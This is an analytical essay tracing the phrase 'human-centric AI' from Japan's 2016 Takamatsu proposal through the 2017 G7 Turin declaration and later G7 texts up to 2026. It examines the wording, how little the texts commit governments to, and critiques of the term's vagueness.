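# "Human-centric AI" in the 2017 G7 Turin Declaration

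## Where the idea came from: Takamatsu 2016 and the months before Turin

The G7 is an informal group of seven countries with large, advanced economies: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The European Union also takes part. On 26 September 2017, the group's ministers for information and communications technology (ICT) and for industry met in Turin under Italy's presidency and issued a joint declaration on the digital transformation of production. One paragraph deals with artificial intelligence (AI). "We share the vision of human-centric A.I.", the ministers wrote (G7, 2017), which they described as AI that "drives innovation and growth in the digital economy". They did not define "human-centric", and it is unclear from the sentence what, if anything, the seven governments committed to by sharing this vision.

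The G7 has no founding treaty and cannot make law, so its declarations do not legally bind its members. A different member holds the presidency each year, hosts the meetings and largely sets the agenda. Heads of government meet at an annual summit and issue their own text. Ministers who share a policy area, such as finance or health, meet separately and agree a declaration on that area. The leaders' text carries more political weight, and leaders can use it to assign work to their ministers. At Taormina in Sicily in May 2017, for example, the G7's leaders adopted an action plan on innovation and asked their ministers for industry, ICT, science, labour and employment to work out the policies. The Turin meeting was part of the ministers' response.

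Neither kind of text is a treaty. States that conclude a treaty intend to bind themselves under international law, usually after ratifying it at home. G7 members do not ratify G7 texts, and no court can enforce them. They are soft law: agreed statements or standards that create political expectations but no legal duty. Members can still take those expectations seriously. The G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto tracks what members promise and whether they deliver. *G7 ICT Ministers Make Advances in Kagawa*, by one of the group's researchers (Dragus 2016), counts 35 "politically obligatory" commitments in a single ministerial declaration and puts the G7 leaders' compliance with their priority ICT commitments from 1996 to 2014 at 84.5%.

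### Takamatsu, April 2016

The declaration that Dragus was counting came from the meeting at which Japan first presented AI principles to the G7. Japan, which then chaired the group, hosted the ICT ministers in Takamatsu on 29 and 30 April 2016. They had not met in this format for about two decades. The Japanese hosts said 21 years, which fits the date of 1995 that Digital Watch's *Open forum* gives for the previous meeting, but Dragus dates it to 1996. Canada and France sent officials instead of ministers (an assistant deputy minister and a director general, respectively). The OECD (the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a body of mostly rich countries) and the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, attended as observers.

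Sanae Takaichi, who headed Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), chaired the Takamatsu meeting. The ministry had become involved in AI through its responsibility for telecommunications. In *Japan's Response to New Technologies*, the law professor Kozuka traces its work on AI to early 2015, when it convened a study group of twelve engineers, economists and industry representatives, but no lawyers. A panel of forty-seven followed in February 2016 to study "networked AI", meaning AI systems that connect to one another and to users over a network. That panel did not report until June, so it was still at work when Takaichi took a list of principles to Takamatsu.

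The list filled one sheet of paper. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Proposal of Discussion toward Formulation of AI R&D Guideline* sets out eight principles, with a line of explanation for each. In substance they are:

1. Transparency: people should be able to explain and verify how the AI network system behaves.
2. User assistance: the system should help its users and give them suitable opportunities to choose.
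3. Controllability: humans should be able to control the system.
4. Security: the system should be robust and dependable.
5. Safety: the system should not endanger the lives or bodies of users or third parties.
6. Privacy: the system should not infringe the privacy of users or third parties.
7. Ethics: people who research and develop networked AI should respect human dignity and individual autonomy.
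8. Accountability: researchers and developers should answer to users and others with a stake in the system.

Two of the eight principles, controllability and ethics, mention humans, but the term "human-centric" does not appear on the sheet. The sheet also has nothing about who would check that a developer had followed the principles.

Below the list, the ministry pointed to the OECD's existing guidelines on privacy and security and wrote that it was necessary "to begin discussions and considerations" toward an international guideline for AI research and development. So Takaichi had brought a draft list and a request to start discussing a guideline that might one day contain it. How much credit the G7 deserves for 2016 depends on this difference, which the press previews had already blurred. The Japan Times (2016) reported two weeks beforehand that Japan would propose "basic rules" and call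 for deeper discussion with bodies such as the OECD. The Nation's *Artificial intelligence rules on agenda for G-7 tech ministers* went further, describing international rules with which developers "will have to comply". Yet the same article reported that Japan hoped only that ministers at the meeting would confirm that as many countries as possible should go on discussing the issue.

### Three accounts of the outcome

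The ministers adopted three documents at Takamatsu: a charter, a Joint Declaration that serves as its action plan, and an annex to the declaration. They did not adopt Takaichi's sheet. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications links to all these papers on its web page *Follow up items about documents of the 2016 G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting*, where it labels only the sheet "Distributed material".

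The G7 ministers' Joint Declaration (G7, 2016) mentions AI once, in paragraph 27, where it is fourth in a list of emerging technologies, after the Internet of Things, big data analytics and 5G and ahead of robotics. The ministers reaffirmed that they would encourage research on all of these, and they planned to ensure that their policies "take into account the broader societal and economic implications" while staying technology neutral. The declaration presents none of the eight principles as a principle for AI, though it discusses privacy and security elsewhere as general matters of data protection and cybersecurity.

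The annex comes closer. It lists projects on which individual members would welcome partners, from Canadian intelligence on spam to Italian plans for digitising cultural heritage. In one entry, Japan, Germany and Italy welcome joint study of networked AI, including an exchange of information on "possible principles in development of networked AI". Only three of the seven members joined this entry, and they welcomed the study of possible principles without adopting any. Italy's involvement matters for the later story because it was to take over the presidency and host the next meeting.

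The G7's *Charter for the Digitally Connected World* (2016), adopted at Takamatsu, does not mention AI. Its "Fundamental Principles" section sets out principles for the internet, covering human rights, the free flow of information, digital connectivity and multistakeholder governance (governance that involves companies, researchers and civil society as well as governments).

The phrase "human-centric" is absent from the declaration, the charter and the annex alike, and so is "human-centred" in either spelling.

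Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications published a transcript of the closing press conference, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (2016), which provides a second account. Takaichi gave AI a prominent place in her remarks. She expected it to match human intelligence some day, and she wanted the G7 to work with the OECD, the ITU and others to assess its effects and "to develop AI development principles". The seven other heads of delegation who then spoke did not bring up AI. They talked about the free flow of data, the goal of bringing another 1.5 billion people online, and how long overdue the meeting was. Ed Vaizey, the British minister, addressed the eight rules only when a reporter from the Kyodo news agency asked for his opinion. He called the Japanese approach "very sensible" and said that the United Kingdom would like to work with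 Japan "in refining these principles", which suggests that the ministers had not adopted them at the meeting.

A summary from the same day by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) supports this. *Outcomes of the G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa* (2016) uses "we agreed" to introduce the results on the Internet of Things, data localisation, terrorism and internet access, but its item on AI begins "Japan proposed".

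The third account came two years later and reads differently. In *Towards AI Network Society*, a March 2018 presentation on Japan's AI policy, MIC official Yukiko Tsuchiya wrote that Takaichi had proposed at Takamatsu that the G7 lead international discussions with a view to guidelines, as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework", and that the participating countries "agreed to her proposal" (Tsuchiya 2018). By Tsuchiya's account, they agreed to hold discussions. The slide could easily be misread to mean that they agreed to the eight principles, but in a footnote she called those a "tentative proposal" which the Japanese side had handed out beforehand.

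On this reading, the three accounts fit together fairly well. The Japan Times reported after the first day that Takaichi considered herself "generally supported in calling for further discussion", and an official could later describe that general support as agreement without misleading anyone much. The annex reflects the support under three countries' names. The words "non-regulatory and non-binding" on the slide do look like hindsight, because they are not on the 2016 sheet but are central to the guidelines that MIC drafted a year later.

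The claim that the G7 adopted AI principles in 2016 is therefore wrong. Japan still treated the principles as undecided after the G7's review meeting in December 2016. The resulting report by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Follow up Report of the Charter and the Joint Declaration*, lists principles for AI under "further challenges". The ministry suggested that the G7 "could lead discussions in 2017" on them and asked the Italian presidency to take up the topic. It also thought the talks might need to concentrate on the benefits of AI. Japanese officials have since claimed only to have made a proposal. A timeline from Japan AISI (2025), the country's AI safety institute, lists "Proposal on AI governance" under April 2016. In *Message by Sanae Takaichi, Prime Minister of Japan*, sent to an international meeting in March 2026, Takaichi (2026) recalled that she had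 "proposed international discussions" on the effects of AI and on principles for developing it.

### Nearer relatives of the phrase

If "human-centric" did not come from Takamatsu, it may have come from work published in the summer of 2017. Between October 2016 and May 2017, the Conference toward AI Network Society, a new panel at Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), turned the eight principles into a full document, the *Draft AI R&D Guidelines for International Discussions*. The ministry published it on 28 July 2017, two months before Turin, with its *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (2017). The draft added a ninth principle, "collaboration", which asks developers to consider whether AI systems can connect and work with one another.

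Five "basic philosophies" precede the principles, and the first is to achieve a "human-centered society". As Kozuka quotes it, all human beings in such a society enjoy the benefits of a life "in harmony with AI networks, while human dignity and individual autonomy are respected". The ministry's Japanese term was 人間中心 (*ningen chūshin*), which a translator could equally render as "human-centric", so the difference in English wording is little evidence of whether the two phrases are related.

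The second philosophy is to share the guidelines internationally as non-binding soft law, and the fourth is to avoid placing an excessive burden on developers. The effect is visible in the wording of the principles. In 2016 the third principle was "ensuring" that humans can control the system. In the 2017 draft, as Tsuchiya's slides summarise it, developers should "pay attention to" controllability. The verb changed in the same way for transparency and security. The official comments are more concrete, and Kozuka notes that under controllability they mention human supervision and the option of shutting a system down or disconnecting it from the network. But he finds that the drafters avoided legal liability and wrote nothing about enforcement. He suspects that the guidelines might serve developers as a kind of safe harbour, because compliance would at least show that they had not acted from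 a bad motive.

The ministers at Turin knew of this work, because the G7 (2017) named it in an annex to their declaration as an example of the debate since Takamatsu. But the declaration's wording matches the Japanese draft only loosely. In the draft, "human-centred" describes society and appears alongside dignity and autonomy. In the declaration, the adjective describes AI and is followed in the same sentence by innovation and growth.

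A closer match for that second half is the *G7 People-Centered Action Plan on Innovation, Skills and Labor*, which the G7 leaders had adopted at Taormina in May. The plan is about how people and firms can profit from new production technology. AI comes up in the second of its nine priorities, where the leaders undertook to promote access to the digital world and to "advance towards the development and use of Artificial Intelligence", calling these "essential drivers of inclusive economic growth and progress". This is near in spirit, and partly in vocabulary, to an AI that "drives innovation and growth". In the summit communiqué, the leaders likewise wanted citizens' needs "at the center of our policies". But "people-centered" occurs only in the plan's title, and the leaders did not explain it or apply it to AI.

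The official link to Taormina is also the stronger of the two. The leaders had instructed their ministers to elaborate the plan, and at Turin the ministers stated that they were responding to it. That shows where their mandate came from, but not where they found the word. Similar wording does not prove that one text drew on another, and phrases like this were common enough to have come from several sources. Kozuka points out that, within Japan alone, the Cabinet Office had its own "human-centered society" in "Society 5.0", the government's name for its national technology goal, which a different part of the bureaucracy ran and MIC had to accommodate. Japanese negotiators may well have supplied the adjective and Italian ones the setting. The ministers referred to both the Japanese guidelines and the Taormina plan but credited the phrase to neither, so only the drafts of the Turin text, or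 the people who negotiated it, could settle the question.

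## What the Turin declaration says and what it commits to

The Turin meeting opened a "G7 Innovation Week" of three ministerial meetings. According to Digital Watch's *G7 Innovation Week* (2017), the ICT and industry ministers met on 25 and 26 September, the science ministers on 27 and 28 September, and the labour ministers on 29 and 30 September. Carlo Calenda, Italy's minister of economic development, hosted the ICT and industry meeting, whose first day was a conference with companies, researchers and civil society. Dawex's *Making the Digital Economy and Society, Inclusive, Open and Secure* (2017), a notice from a company whose co-founder was on the guest list, lists the four session topics: small firms, data flows, cybersecurity for business, and "a beneficial A.I. in digital society".

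AI was therefore a quarter of Monday's conference programme. It has a much smaller share of the declaration that the ministers issued on Tuesday, *Making the Next Production Revolution Inclusive, Open and Secure*. "Next Production Revolution" is the OECD's name for what robotics, 3D printing, data analysis and AI are doing to manufacturing. The G7 text has 58 numbered paragraphs under three priorities, which the leaders had set at Taormina:

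- Inclusiveness covers small firms and start-ups, with thirteen paragraphs.
- Openness covers the free flow of data, broadband networks and technical standards.
- Security covers cybersecurity for business and intellectual property.

The declaration gives AI one paragraph, number 44, at the end of the part on openness. The main text otherwise mentions AI only in paragraph 22, in a list of technologies that create new markets. None of the fourteen guiding principles near the front is about AI. By comparison, intellectual property has five paragraphs and technical standards have four. The ministers did give AI one of the three annexes, which is less than two pages long. *G7 Industry ICT 2017* (2017), a summary of the meeting by its host, Italy's Ministry of Economic Development, explains that AI came under openness because the word included "the possibility of sharing the benefits of artificial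 intelligence".

### What industry and the innovators asked for

Four days before the declaration, the trade association DIGITALEUROPE (2017) and 15 other industry groups from G7 countries published *Global Industry Association Recommended Outcomes for G7 2017*, a list of requests that mentions AI once, as an example of an emerging technology. The groups wanted any new regulation of such technologies to rest on evidence and accepted definitions, and to address "a specific and demonstrated current harm to consumers or competition", which would exclude rules against harms that had not yet occurred.

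The ministers gave industry some of what it wanted on other subjects. They restated their opposition to unjustified requirements to store data locally and to general requirements that companies hand over source code to sell software in a country. They did not adopt the industry test for AI regulation, but they also announced no AI regulation for it to apply to.

The second set of proposals came from the I-7, or "Strategic Advisory Board to G7 Leaders on People-Centered Innovation", which met for the first time on the day of the conference. It had 38 expert members, according to *G7 ICT Ministers* (Ermert, 2017), a report for the news service Intellectual Property Watch. They split into three sessions, and those in the AI session discussed governments mainly as users of AI. *Innovators' Key Points to G7 leaders* (Team Digitale, 2017) records their narrow question: how AI could help governments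 make better decisions and deliver services more effectively.

I7's *I 7 Session Summary AI* (2017) proposes that governments write ethics guidelines on the use of sensitive data, pay special attention to whether they can explain their models to citizens, and build a shared repository of trained models. It adds that they might use AI to personalise taxes and subsidies, so that citizens would no longer have to prove that they qualify. One working group urged the G7 countries to "promote a human centered approach" together, partly because it saw such unity as a "preventative measure" towards states outside the G7 that might have other attitudes to AI.

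This clearly resembles the ministers' phrase, but the experts met only one day before the declaration came out. Governments usually negotiate such texts well in advance, so the I-7 is an unlikely source. In the declaration, the ministers "welcome" the I-7's meeting and "take note" of its chair's summary. In diplomatic usage, taking note of a document means acknowledging receipt without endorsing it. The annex on AI contains none of the AI session's specific proposals.

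Reporters focused on other subjects. Ermert's headline was about data flows and intellectual property, and she mentioned AI only in passing, as one of the subjects with its own document. Research Professional News' *G7 to prioritise AI, big data and the future of work* (2017) has AI in its headline, but the article previews the I-7's agenda. Calenda had warned on Monday evening that digitalisation would "create winners and losers" and that people might turn against it as they had against globalisation. Protests did take place on Saturday, at the labour ministers' meeting. According to Daily Sabah's *Italian police clash with protesters at Turin's G7 labor meeting* (2017), the demonstrators' main complaints were low pay and short-term contracts.

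### The AI texts, verb by verb

The verbs in a G7 text show how much the governments were willing to promise. "We recognise" introduces an opinion, "we intend to" a plan, and "we will" a commitment. The table sorts the statements in paragraph 44 and Annex 2 by their verbs, from weakest to strongest.

| Verb | Where | What the ministers attached to it | What a government has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
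| "may", "could", "has the potential to" | Annex 2, opening | Five sentences on the benefits of AI for efficiency, industry, health, the environment, disabled people and ageing societies | Nothing |
| "recognise" | Paragraph 44 | AI could bring "immense benefits" | Nothing |
| "believe" | Paragraph 44 | Everyone with a stake in AI has a role in "an exchange of perspectives" | Nothing definite |
| "share the vision" | Paragraph 44 | Human-centric AI "which drives innovation and growth" | Nothing definite |
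| "further develop this vision" | Paragraph 44 | A reference to Annex 2 | Whatever Annex 2 requires |
| "recognise the need for" | Annex 2 | More "information sharing and discussion" | Talk, at no stated time |
| "acknowledge that" | Annex 2 | Advancing AI is also a matter of understanding its effects and "ensuring" a human-centric approach | Nothing definite |
| "acknowledge the importance of" | Annex 2 | Four kinds of study and discussion | Nothing definite |
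| "look forward to" | Annex 2, last sentence | More dialogue and a better understanding of cooperation on AI, with support from the OECD | Take part, by implication |
| "will play our role to make sure" | Annex 2, last sentence but one | A dialogue that raises awareness and channels efforts towards "socially beneficial" AI | Support the dialogue |

The ministers acknowledged that advancing AI is "a matter of" ensuring a human-centric approach. This describes what advancing AI involves, but it does not commit their governments to ensuring such an approach, which would have been a substantial promise.

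They acknowledged the importance of four undemanding activities. The first is "understanding that" the economic, ethical, cultural, regulatory and legal issues "are thoroughly researched and understood". Taken literally, this means knowing that other people understand the issues, but it is probably a drafting slip for making sure that they do. The second is "noting" existing discussions. The third is "exploring" policy and regulatory approaches that address the "technical and societal considerations posed by A.I.", and the fourth is "having a better understanding" of how society can share the potential of AI fairly and how workers can get the skills they need.

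In the one remaining sentence that uses "will" in the first person, the ministers undertook to help ensure that a dialogue would raise awareness of the need for a human-centric approach. A government could keep this promise by holding a conference, without adopting the approach itself.

The Japanese Cabinet Office's *国際的な議論等諸外国の動向* (2018), a briefing on international AI discussions, makes the ministers' text sound slightly more purposeful than it does in English. It states that the ministers at Turin "agreed" (合意) to develop the vision further through the multistakeholder exchange in Annex 2. The English wording is ambiguous, because "G7 multistakeholder exchange" is the title of the annex and possibly also the name of a continuing activity. The briefing's provisional translation also turns the neutral "considerations" of the third point into 懸念, or "concerns".

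Neither AI text contains a deadline or a budget. The ministers created no new body to work on AI, asked no one to report on progress and set no rules for companies. Some of this is true of G7 declarations in general, so the rest of the document is a better comparison. In Annex 1, on small firms, and Annex 3, on cybersecurity, the ministers repeatedly wrote that they "intend to" take steps such as running awareness campaigns about cyber risks or considering tax credits for research. That phrase does not appear in Annex 2, on AI. Annex 1 also names Germany, France and Japan as the countries behind an online map of examples of new technology in use.

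The main text also has goals with dates. In paragraph 35 the ministers reaffirmed their goal of bringing 1.5 billion new users online by 2020, and they encouraged connectivity for everyone in their own countries by 2025. These goals are no more legally binding than the sentence on AI, but progress towards them can be measured, which is hard to do for a shared vision. *G7香川・高松情報通信大臣会合フォローアップ報告書（概要版）*, the summary of the follow-up report on Takamatsu by Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, estimates that about 300 million people came online in 2015–16. Five years at that rate would just reach the 2020 target.

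### What "human-centric" means in the two texts

The ministers used "human-centric" once in paragraph 44 and three times in Annex 2, once in the title and twice in the body. They did not define it in either place, so readers have to infer its meaning from the surrounding words, which differ between the two.

The declaration uses "human-centric" to describe a kind of AI that brings innovation and growth. Its next sentence says that the exchange of perspectives should contribute to "social well-being" as well as economic growth. The annex uses the word to describe an "approach" governments take to advancing the technology, and this approach is to be "in harmony with our laws, our policies and our values".

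Annex 2 is more promising than paragraph 44 because it brings in something other than the economy. But the standard it sets is whatever laws and values the seven governments already have. Their laws on privacy and employment differed in 2017, and the ministers did not list the values they had in mind. "Our values" could reasonably be read to include those in the declaration's guiding principles, where the ministers called privacy "a fundamental value" and stated that people have the same human rights online as offline. However, the ministers did not make that connection, and neither paragraph 44 nor Annex 2 mentions human rights.

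The annex mentions safety, transparency and accountability only as topics for discussion. The second of its four points lists nine such topics: economic growth, job creation, productivity and innovation, followed by accountability, transparency, privacy, cybersecurity and safety. The last five were also on the sheet of eight principles that Takaichi had taken to Takamatsu, and the annex's first point refers to "ethical" issues. Nothing in the annex corresponds to her principle that humans should be able to control AI systems. It is not known whether someone removed it in negotiation or nobody proposed it.

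### Is the vagueness a fault?

Scholars have criticised the general use of "human-centric" and "human-centred" as policy terms. *Human-centricity in AI governance* argues that policymakers borrowed the idea from human-centred design, a method for building products around their users, without working out how it should change for governance. It adds that they then used the idea mainly to refer to human and fundamental rights, which are necessary but not sufficient for people to flourish. It also objects that they write as if the term had a settled meaning, when on closer inspection it "proves to be ambiguous".

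The third complaint fits Turin exactly. The second, if anything, understates the problem, since the ministers did not link the term to rights at all. *An overview of research on human-centered design* (2023) similarly calls human-centric a "core but multi-voiced concept" in national AI strategies, where it stands for a set of ethical and human rights principles. The ministers at Turin used the term without attaching any such set of principles to it.

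The legal scholar Matt Blaszczyk takes the criticism further in an essay on "empty humanism". According to the summary in Digital Watch's *Beware the language of human flourishing in AI regulation*, he argues that humanistic language is widespread in AI policy but often lacks meaningful legal substance, and that some people use it to preserve the status quo. On this view, a vague phrase can do harm by giving the impression that governments have dealt with a problem.

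DataEthics' *The EU human centric approach to AI* defends "human-centric AI" as a basis for global governance and gives the term some content, including "prioritising human welfare and flourishing over the economic success of an AI system". A government could use this criterion to decide what to do when the two conflict. The Turin ministers did not state it. They put human-centric AI and economic growth in the same sentence, as though the two would always go together, and gave no guidance for cases in which they do not.

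A precise definition might have prevented the ministers from reaching any agreement. Governments with different policies can all sign a loose phrase and then begin working on the details. The Cabinet Office briefing provides some evidence for this. In November 2017, the OECD's committee on digital economy policy discussed whether to work towards a recommendation on AI. Twelve members, including five of the G7 countries and the EU, spoke in favour but disagreed on what the work should cover. The United Kingdom and Canada suggested limiting it to transparency, trust and ethics, the Netherlands wanted to add access to data, and Japan warned that a recommendation must not be regulatory or binding in a way that would discourage AI development. The committee still approved an analytical report as a first step.

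So governments can start work together before they agree on its scope. The episode is weaker evidence about the Turin phrase itself, because seven of the twelve supporters were not G7 countries, and the twelve were supporting a work plan from the OECD's secretariat. France and the United States, which had shared the vision at Turin, were not among them. Even if the defence is right, it justifies vague wording only as a beginning, so the value of the wording depends on someone making it more precise later. Until then the critics have the stronger argument, because nobody could use the Turin text to decide whether a particular policy was human-centric.

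### Three misreadings

On regulation, the ministers at Turin went no further than noting the importance of "exploring" approaches, and they set no rules for AI. The annex mentions Japan's "A.I. R&D Guidelines", which contain principles for developers, but the ministers did not endorse them. They cited the guidelines only as an example of the "national and international events" that had encouraged an "exchange of views".

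The pledge is also easy to misattribute to heads of government, because people often write "the G7" without distinguishing leaders from ministers. Even an official English press release from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, *Results of G7 ICT and Industry Ministerial Meeting* (2017), describes "the leaders of the G7 countries" holding a "ministerial-level discussion". The heads of government had met four months earlier at Taormina, and they did not make their first detailed AI commitments as a group until 2018. Some of the people at Turin ranked below full minister. Japan sent Shinsuke Okuno, a state minister (the deputy to a cabinet minister), and Daisaku Hiraki, a parliamentary vice-minister for the economy. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Vice-President Ansip, Commissioners Thyssen and Moedas participate in the G7 ministerial meetings* lists both men among the planned meetings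 of Andrus Ansip, the European Commission's vice-president.

The ministers wrote nothing in paragraph 44 or Annex 2 about supervising an AI system, overruling it or switching it off. Readers can easily misread "human-centric" as a promise of human oversight because the similar term "human-centred AI" now suggests this among researchers who study how people use AI. *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)* (2025) associates that term with "meaningful human oversight throughout the AI lifecycle" and describes a framework by the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, in which designers treat human control and machine autonomy as separate scales, so a system can be high on both. But Shneiderman published that framework in 2020, and the other early framework that the paper credits dates from 2019, so the ministers could not have been referring to either in 2017.

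## How later G7 texts used the phrase, 2018 to 2026

The G7's innovation ministers used the phrase again six months after Turin, in a statement on AI from their meeting in Montreal on 27 and 28 March 2018, under Canada's presidency. They recalled that their colleagues at Turin had "expressed a vision of human-centric AI for innovation and economic growth" (G7, 2018). They wanted to build on this "common vision", which they said "requires care in the development and deployment of this promising technology".

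The ministers also gave some idea of what care might involve, writing that trust in AI could grow through respect for privacy, mechanisms to make AI systems accountable, efforts to prevent misuse, and "guidance on human intervention in AI decision-making processes". This guidance is closer than anything in the Turin texts to the principle of human control that Japan had brought to Takamatsu in 2016. But the ministers looked to "initiatives, notably those led by industry" to provide it.

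### Charlevoix, June 2018

The G7 heads of government took up the phrase at their summit in Charlevoix, Quebec. The preamble to their *Charlevoix Common Vision for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* cites the "human-centric vision" of the "Torino Declaration". The first of the document's twelve commitments is to "endeavour to promote human-centric AI and commercial adoption of AI".

Committing to endeavour to promote human-centric AI is only slightly stronger than sharing a vision of it. The commitment requires a government only to try to encourage such AI, and a few speeches would probably be enough to meet it. The leaders also paired human-centric AI with business, as the Turin declaration had.

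The same commitment also promises "appropriate technical, ethical and technologically neutral approaches", then lists the means after the word "by": safeguarding privacy, investing in cybersecurity, enforcing privacy law, informing people about the laws on how AI systems may use their data, and promoting industry research on safety and data quality. Grammatically, "by" could apply to the whole commitment or only to the "approaches". If it applies to the whole commitment, the list is the closest the leaders came to a definition, and human-centric AI is mostly a matter of data protection. If it applies only to the "approaches", the phrase is as undefined as it was at Turin.

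The leaders make firmer promises elsewhere in the document. In the eleventh commitment they promise to "ensure" that the design of AI respects the applicable privacy frameworks. In the sixth they promise to foster initiatives on safety and transparency and to provide guidance on human intervention, this time without the remark about industry. Neither commitment contains the phrase "human-centric", and removing it from the first commitment would not change the meaning of either.

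### Did Trump's withdrawal reach the AI text?

President Trump left Charlevoix early and then announced on Twitter that the United States would not endorse the summit communiqué. It is unclear whether he also meant to disown the Common Vision on AI, a separate document issued in the name of "the Leaders of the G7" with no American reservation. By contrast, the same summit's commitment on the Paris climate agreement, which the United States did not join, lists the six other members and the EU by name.

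The G7 Research Group continued to treat the United States as a party to most of the summit's commitments. The *2018 G7 Charlevoix Summit Interim Compliance Report* (Hou, Tops and Ou, 2019) left the country unscored on only a few, such as those on the Paris Agreement and the Ocean Plastics Charter. However, these scores came from outside analysts and are weak evidence of what the American government thought it had agreed to.

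The answer makes little practical difference, because the Common Vision is soft law and imposed no legal duties. Trump also does not seem to have objected to the term "human-centric". He was president again when the G7 leaders used it in 2025, and his administration took part when the digital ministers used it in 2026.

### Hiroshima and the world of work, 2023 and 2024

Japan held the presidency again in 2023. In Takasaki that April, the digital ministers reaffirmed their commitment to human-centric and trustworthy AI based on the OECD's principles. In May the leaders launched the Hiroshima AI Process, largely in response to the spread of systems that generate text and images. By the end of October it had produced guiding principles and a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

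These documents list human-centricity among the values developers should respect, along with the rule of law and human rights. The steps they set out for developers are much more specific: looking for risks before releasing a system, publishing its capabilities and limitations, and protecting it against theft and attack. A company could take all of these steps without deciding what "human-centric" means.

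The code also gained a way for outsiders to see who claims to follow it, which Turin and Charlevoix never had. Under a reporting framework that began operating in February 2025, developers answer a common set of questions about their conduct, and the OECD publishes the answers. *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明 専門ハイレベルグループ設置も選択肢* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that 19 organisations had responded by April 2025, and that the answers of 31 organisations to a revised version of the questions were published in October 2026. Seven were Japanese companies both times, so all the growth came from elsewhere. Participation is voluntary, and the answers are self-reported.

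Italy's presidency in 2024 produced a plan on AI at work, a subject that fell to the labour ministers. When the leaders later cited the plan by its title, they gave its subject as the "human-centered adoption" of AI by employers and workers. The adjective now described how people adopt AI, whereas it had described a kind of AI in the Turin declaration and an approach to advancing AI in the annex. When the leaders returned to the plan in 2025, the only concrete step they named was "a voluntary compendium of best practices".

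### From Kananaskis to Paris: measures for adoption

At Kananaskis, Canada, in June 2025, the phrase stood in the opening sentence of a leaders' statement on AI and prosperity. The G7 leaders recognised "the potential of a human-centric approach" to AI to "grow prosperity, benefit societies and address pressing global challenges". Among G7 texts on AI, this one is unusually practical. The leaders:

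- launched a "GovAI Grand Challenge", with a series of "Rapid Solution Labs" to solve problems that governments meet in adopting AI;
- set up a G7 AI Network to run it and to build a catalogue of AI tools that members can share;
- adopted a roadmap for small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs), including a promised "blueprint" of policies and worked examples;
- told ministers to deliver a workplan on AI and energy before the end of the year.

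Goheen and van Nieuwstadt (2026), in *G7 France*, count 150 commitments at Kananaskis and note that leaders prioritized adopting AI, especially in small firms.

Much of this had happened by the time the industry, digital and technology ministers met in Montreal on 9 December 2025. They reported that the AI network existed and had held its labs, and that the Canadian presidency had launched the blueprint. They also published a toolkit for small firms. The G7's *Statement on the SME AI Adoption Blueprint* (2025) presents the work as a response to the leaders' June commitments. By May 2026 the ministers were citing the energy workplan too.

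The G7 (2025) ministers still used the phrase in their main declaration in December, where they considered it important to "promote a human-centric approach" and to create conditions for the wide adoption of AI. In the next sentence they wanted AI that "drives innovation and growth", the same words that followed "human-centric A.I." in 2017, but they added that it should benefit people and respect "applicable legal frameworks, including human rights". The ministers at Turin had not linked AI to human rights, so this was a real addition, although it referred to frameworks that already applied.

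None of the measures depends on the phrase. The blueprint collects policies that governments "can choose to implement" and examples that firms can copy, and the toolkit explains existing resources. The leaders did not make human-centricity a condition for entering the Grand Challenge or for listing a tool in the catalogue. They used other words for their more specific safeguards, saying that public-sector AI should respect human rights and privacy, and that AI for small firms should respect personal data and intellectual property.

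When the G7 digital and technology ministers met in Paris on 29 May 2026, they repeated the opening claim of the Kananaskis statement almost word for word (G7, 2026). The leaders had written about the potential of a human-centric approach to AI to do three things. The ministers reaffirmed "the potential of artificial intelligence" to do the same three, and their sentence serves its purpose just as well without "human-centric".

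They used it twice elsewhere. In one passage they affirmed that secure, responsible and trustworthy AI "with human-centric approach" is a foundation for faster innovation, trust and adoption. In the other, they noted that the G7's work had strengthened their "collective commitment to human-centric adoption", which they saw reflected in the larger number of companies reporting under the Hiroshima process. More developers are therefore willing to fill in the questionnaire, but we cannot tell from this whether their systems, or the ways people adopt them, have become more human-centric, since nobody has set out what would count.

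The new measures in Paris were again separate from the wording: a tool for small firms to assess their readiness for AI, shared terms for different degrees of openness in AI models, and discussions on making risk assessments comparable. The negotiators' disagreements also seem to have been about other matters. CP24's *Digital G7 reaches limited deal on child protection, AI energy impact* (2026) reports that the energy impact of AI was a key sticking point with the United States, and that the final text deals with it only as energy consumption. There is no sign that governments argued over "human-centric", as they do over wording that may burden them.

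### Évian and the autumn of 2026

The leaders met at Évian, France, from 15 to 17 June 2026. Two days earlier, *2026 Evian Summit Goals Set* (Goheen and Van Nieuwstadt, 2026) listed the goals against which the G7 Research Group would judge the summit. The first goal for the digital economy was a reaffirmation of "safe, reliable, and human-centered" AI. The analysts chose this goal and wrote it in imitation of G7 language; no government had agreed to it.

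Macron (2026), in *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*, listed nine statements that the leaders had adopted unanimously. None is devoted to AI. Three with passages on the subject do not contain the phrase in any spelling:

- In the G7's *Leaders' Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), the leaders ask finance ministers and central bank governors to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI further, and the G7's group of cyber experts to share more information about frontier models, the most capable AI systems.
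- In a call on protecting minors online, the G7 leaders want companies to build safety settings for children into conversational AI by default. They ask their ministers to assess progress by the end of the year.
- In a call on cancer, the G7 leaders intend to promote the "secure, responsible and trustworthy" use of AI in care, three adjectives which they had also used at Kananaskis.

The other six cover subjects such as Ebola, critical minerals and drug trafficking. The leaders had not written the kind of general statement on AI in which the phrase usually appears, so its absence may not mean they decided to retire it. They could still give their ministers tasks on AI without it, and the review of child protection has a firmer deadline than anything attached to human-centric AI in 2017 or 2018.

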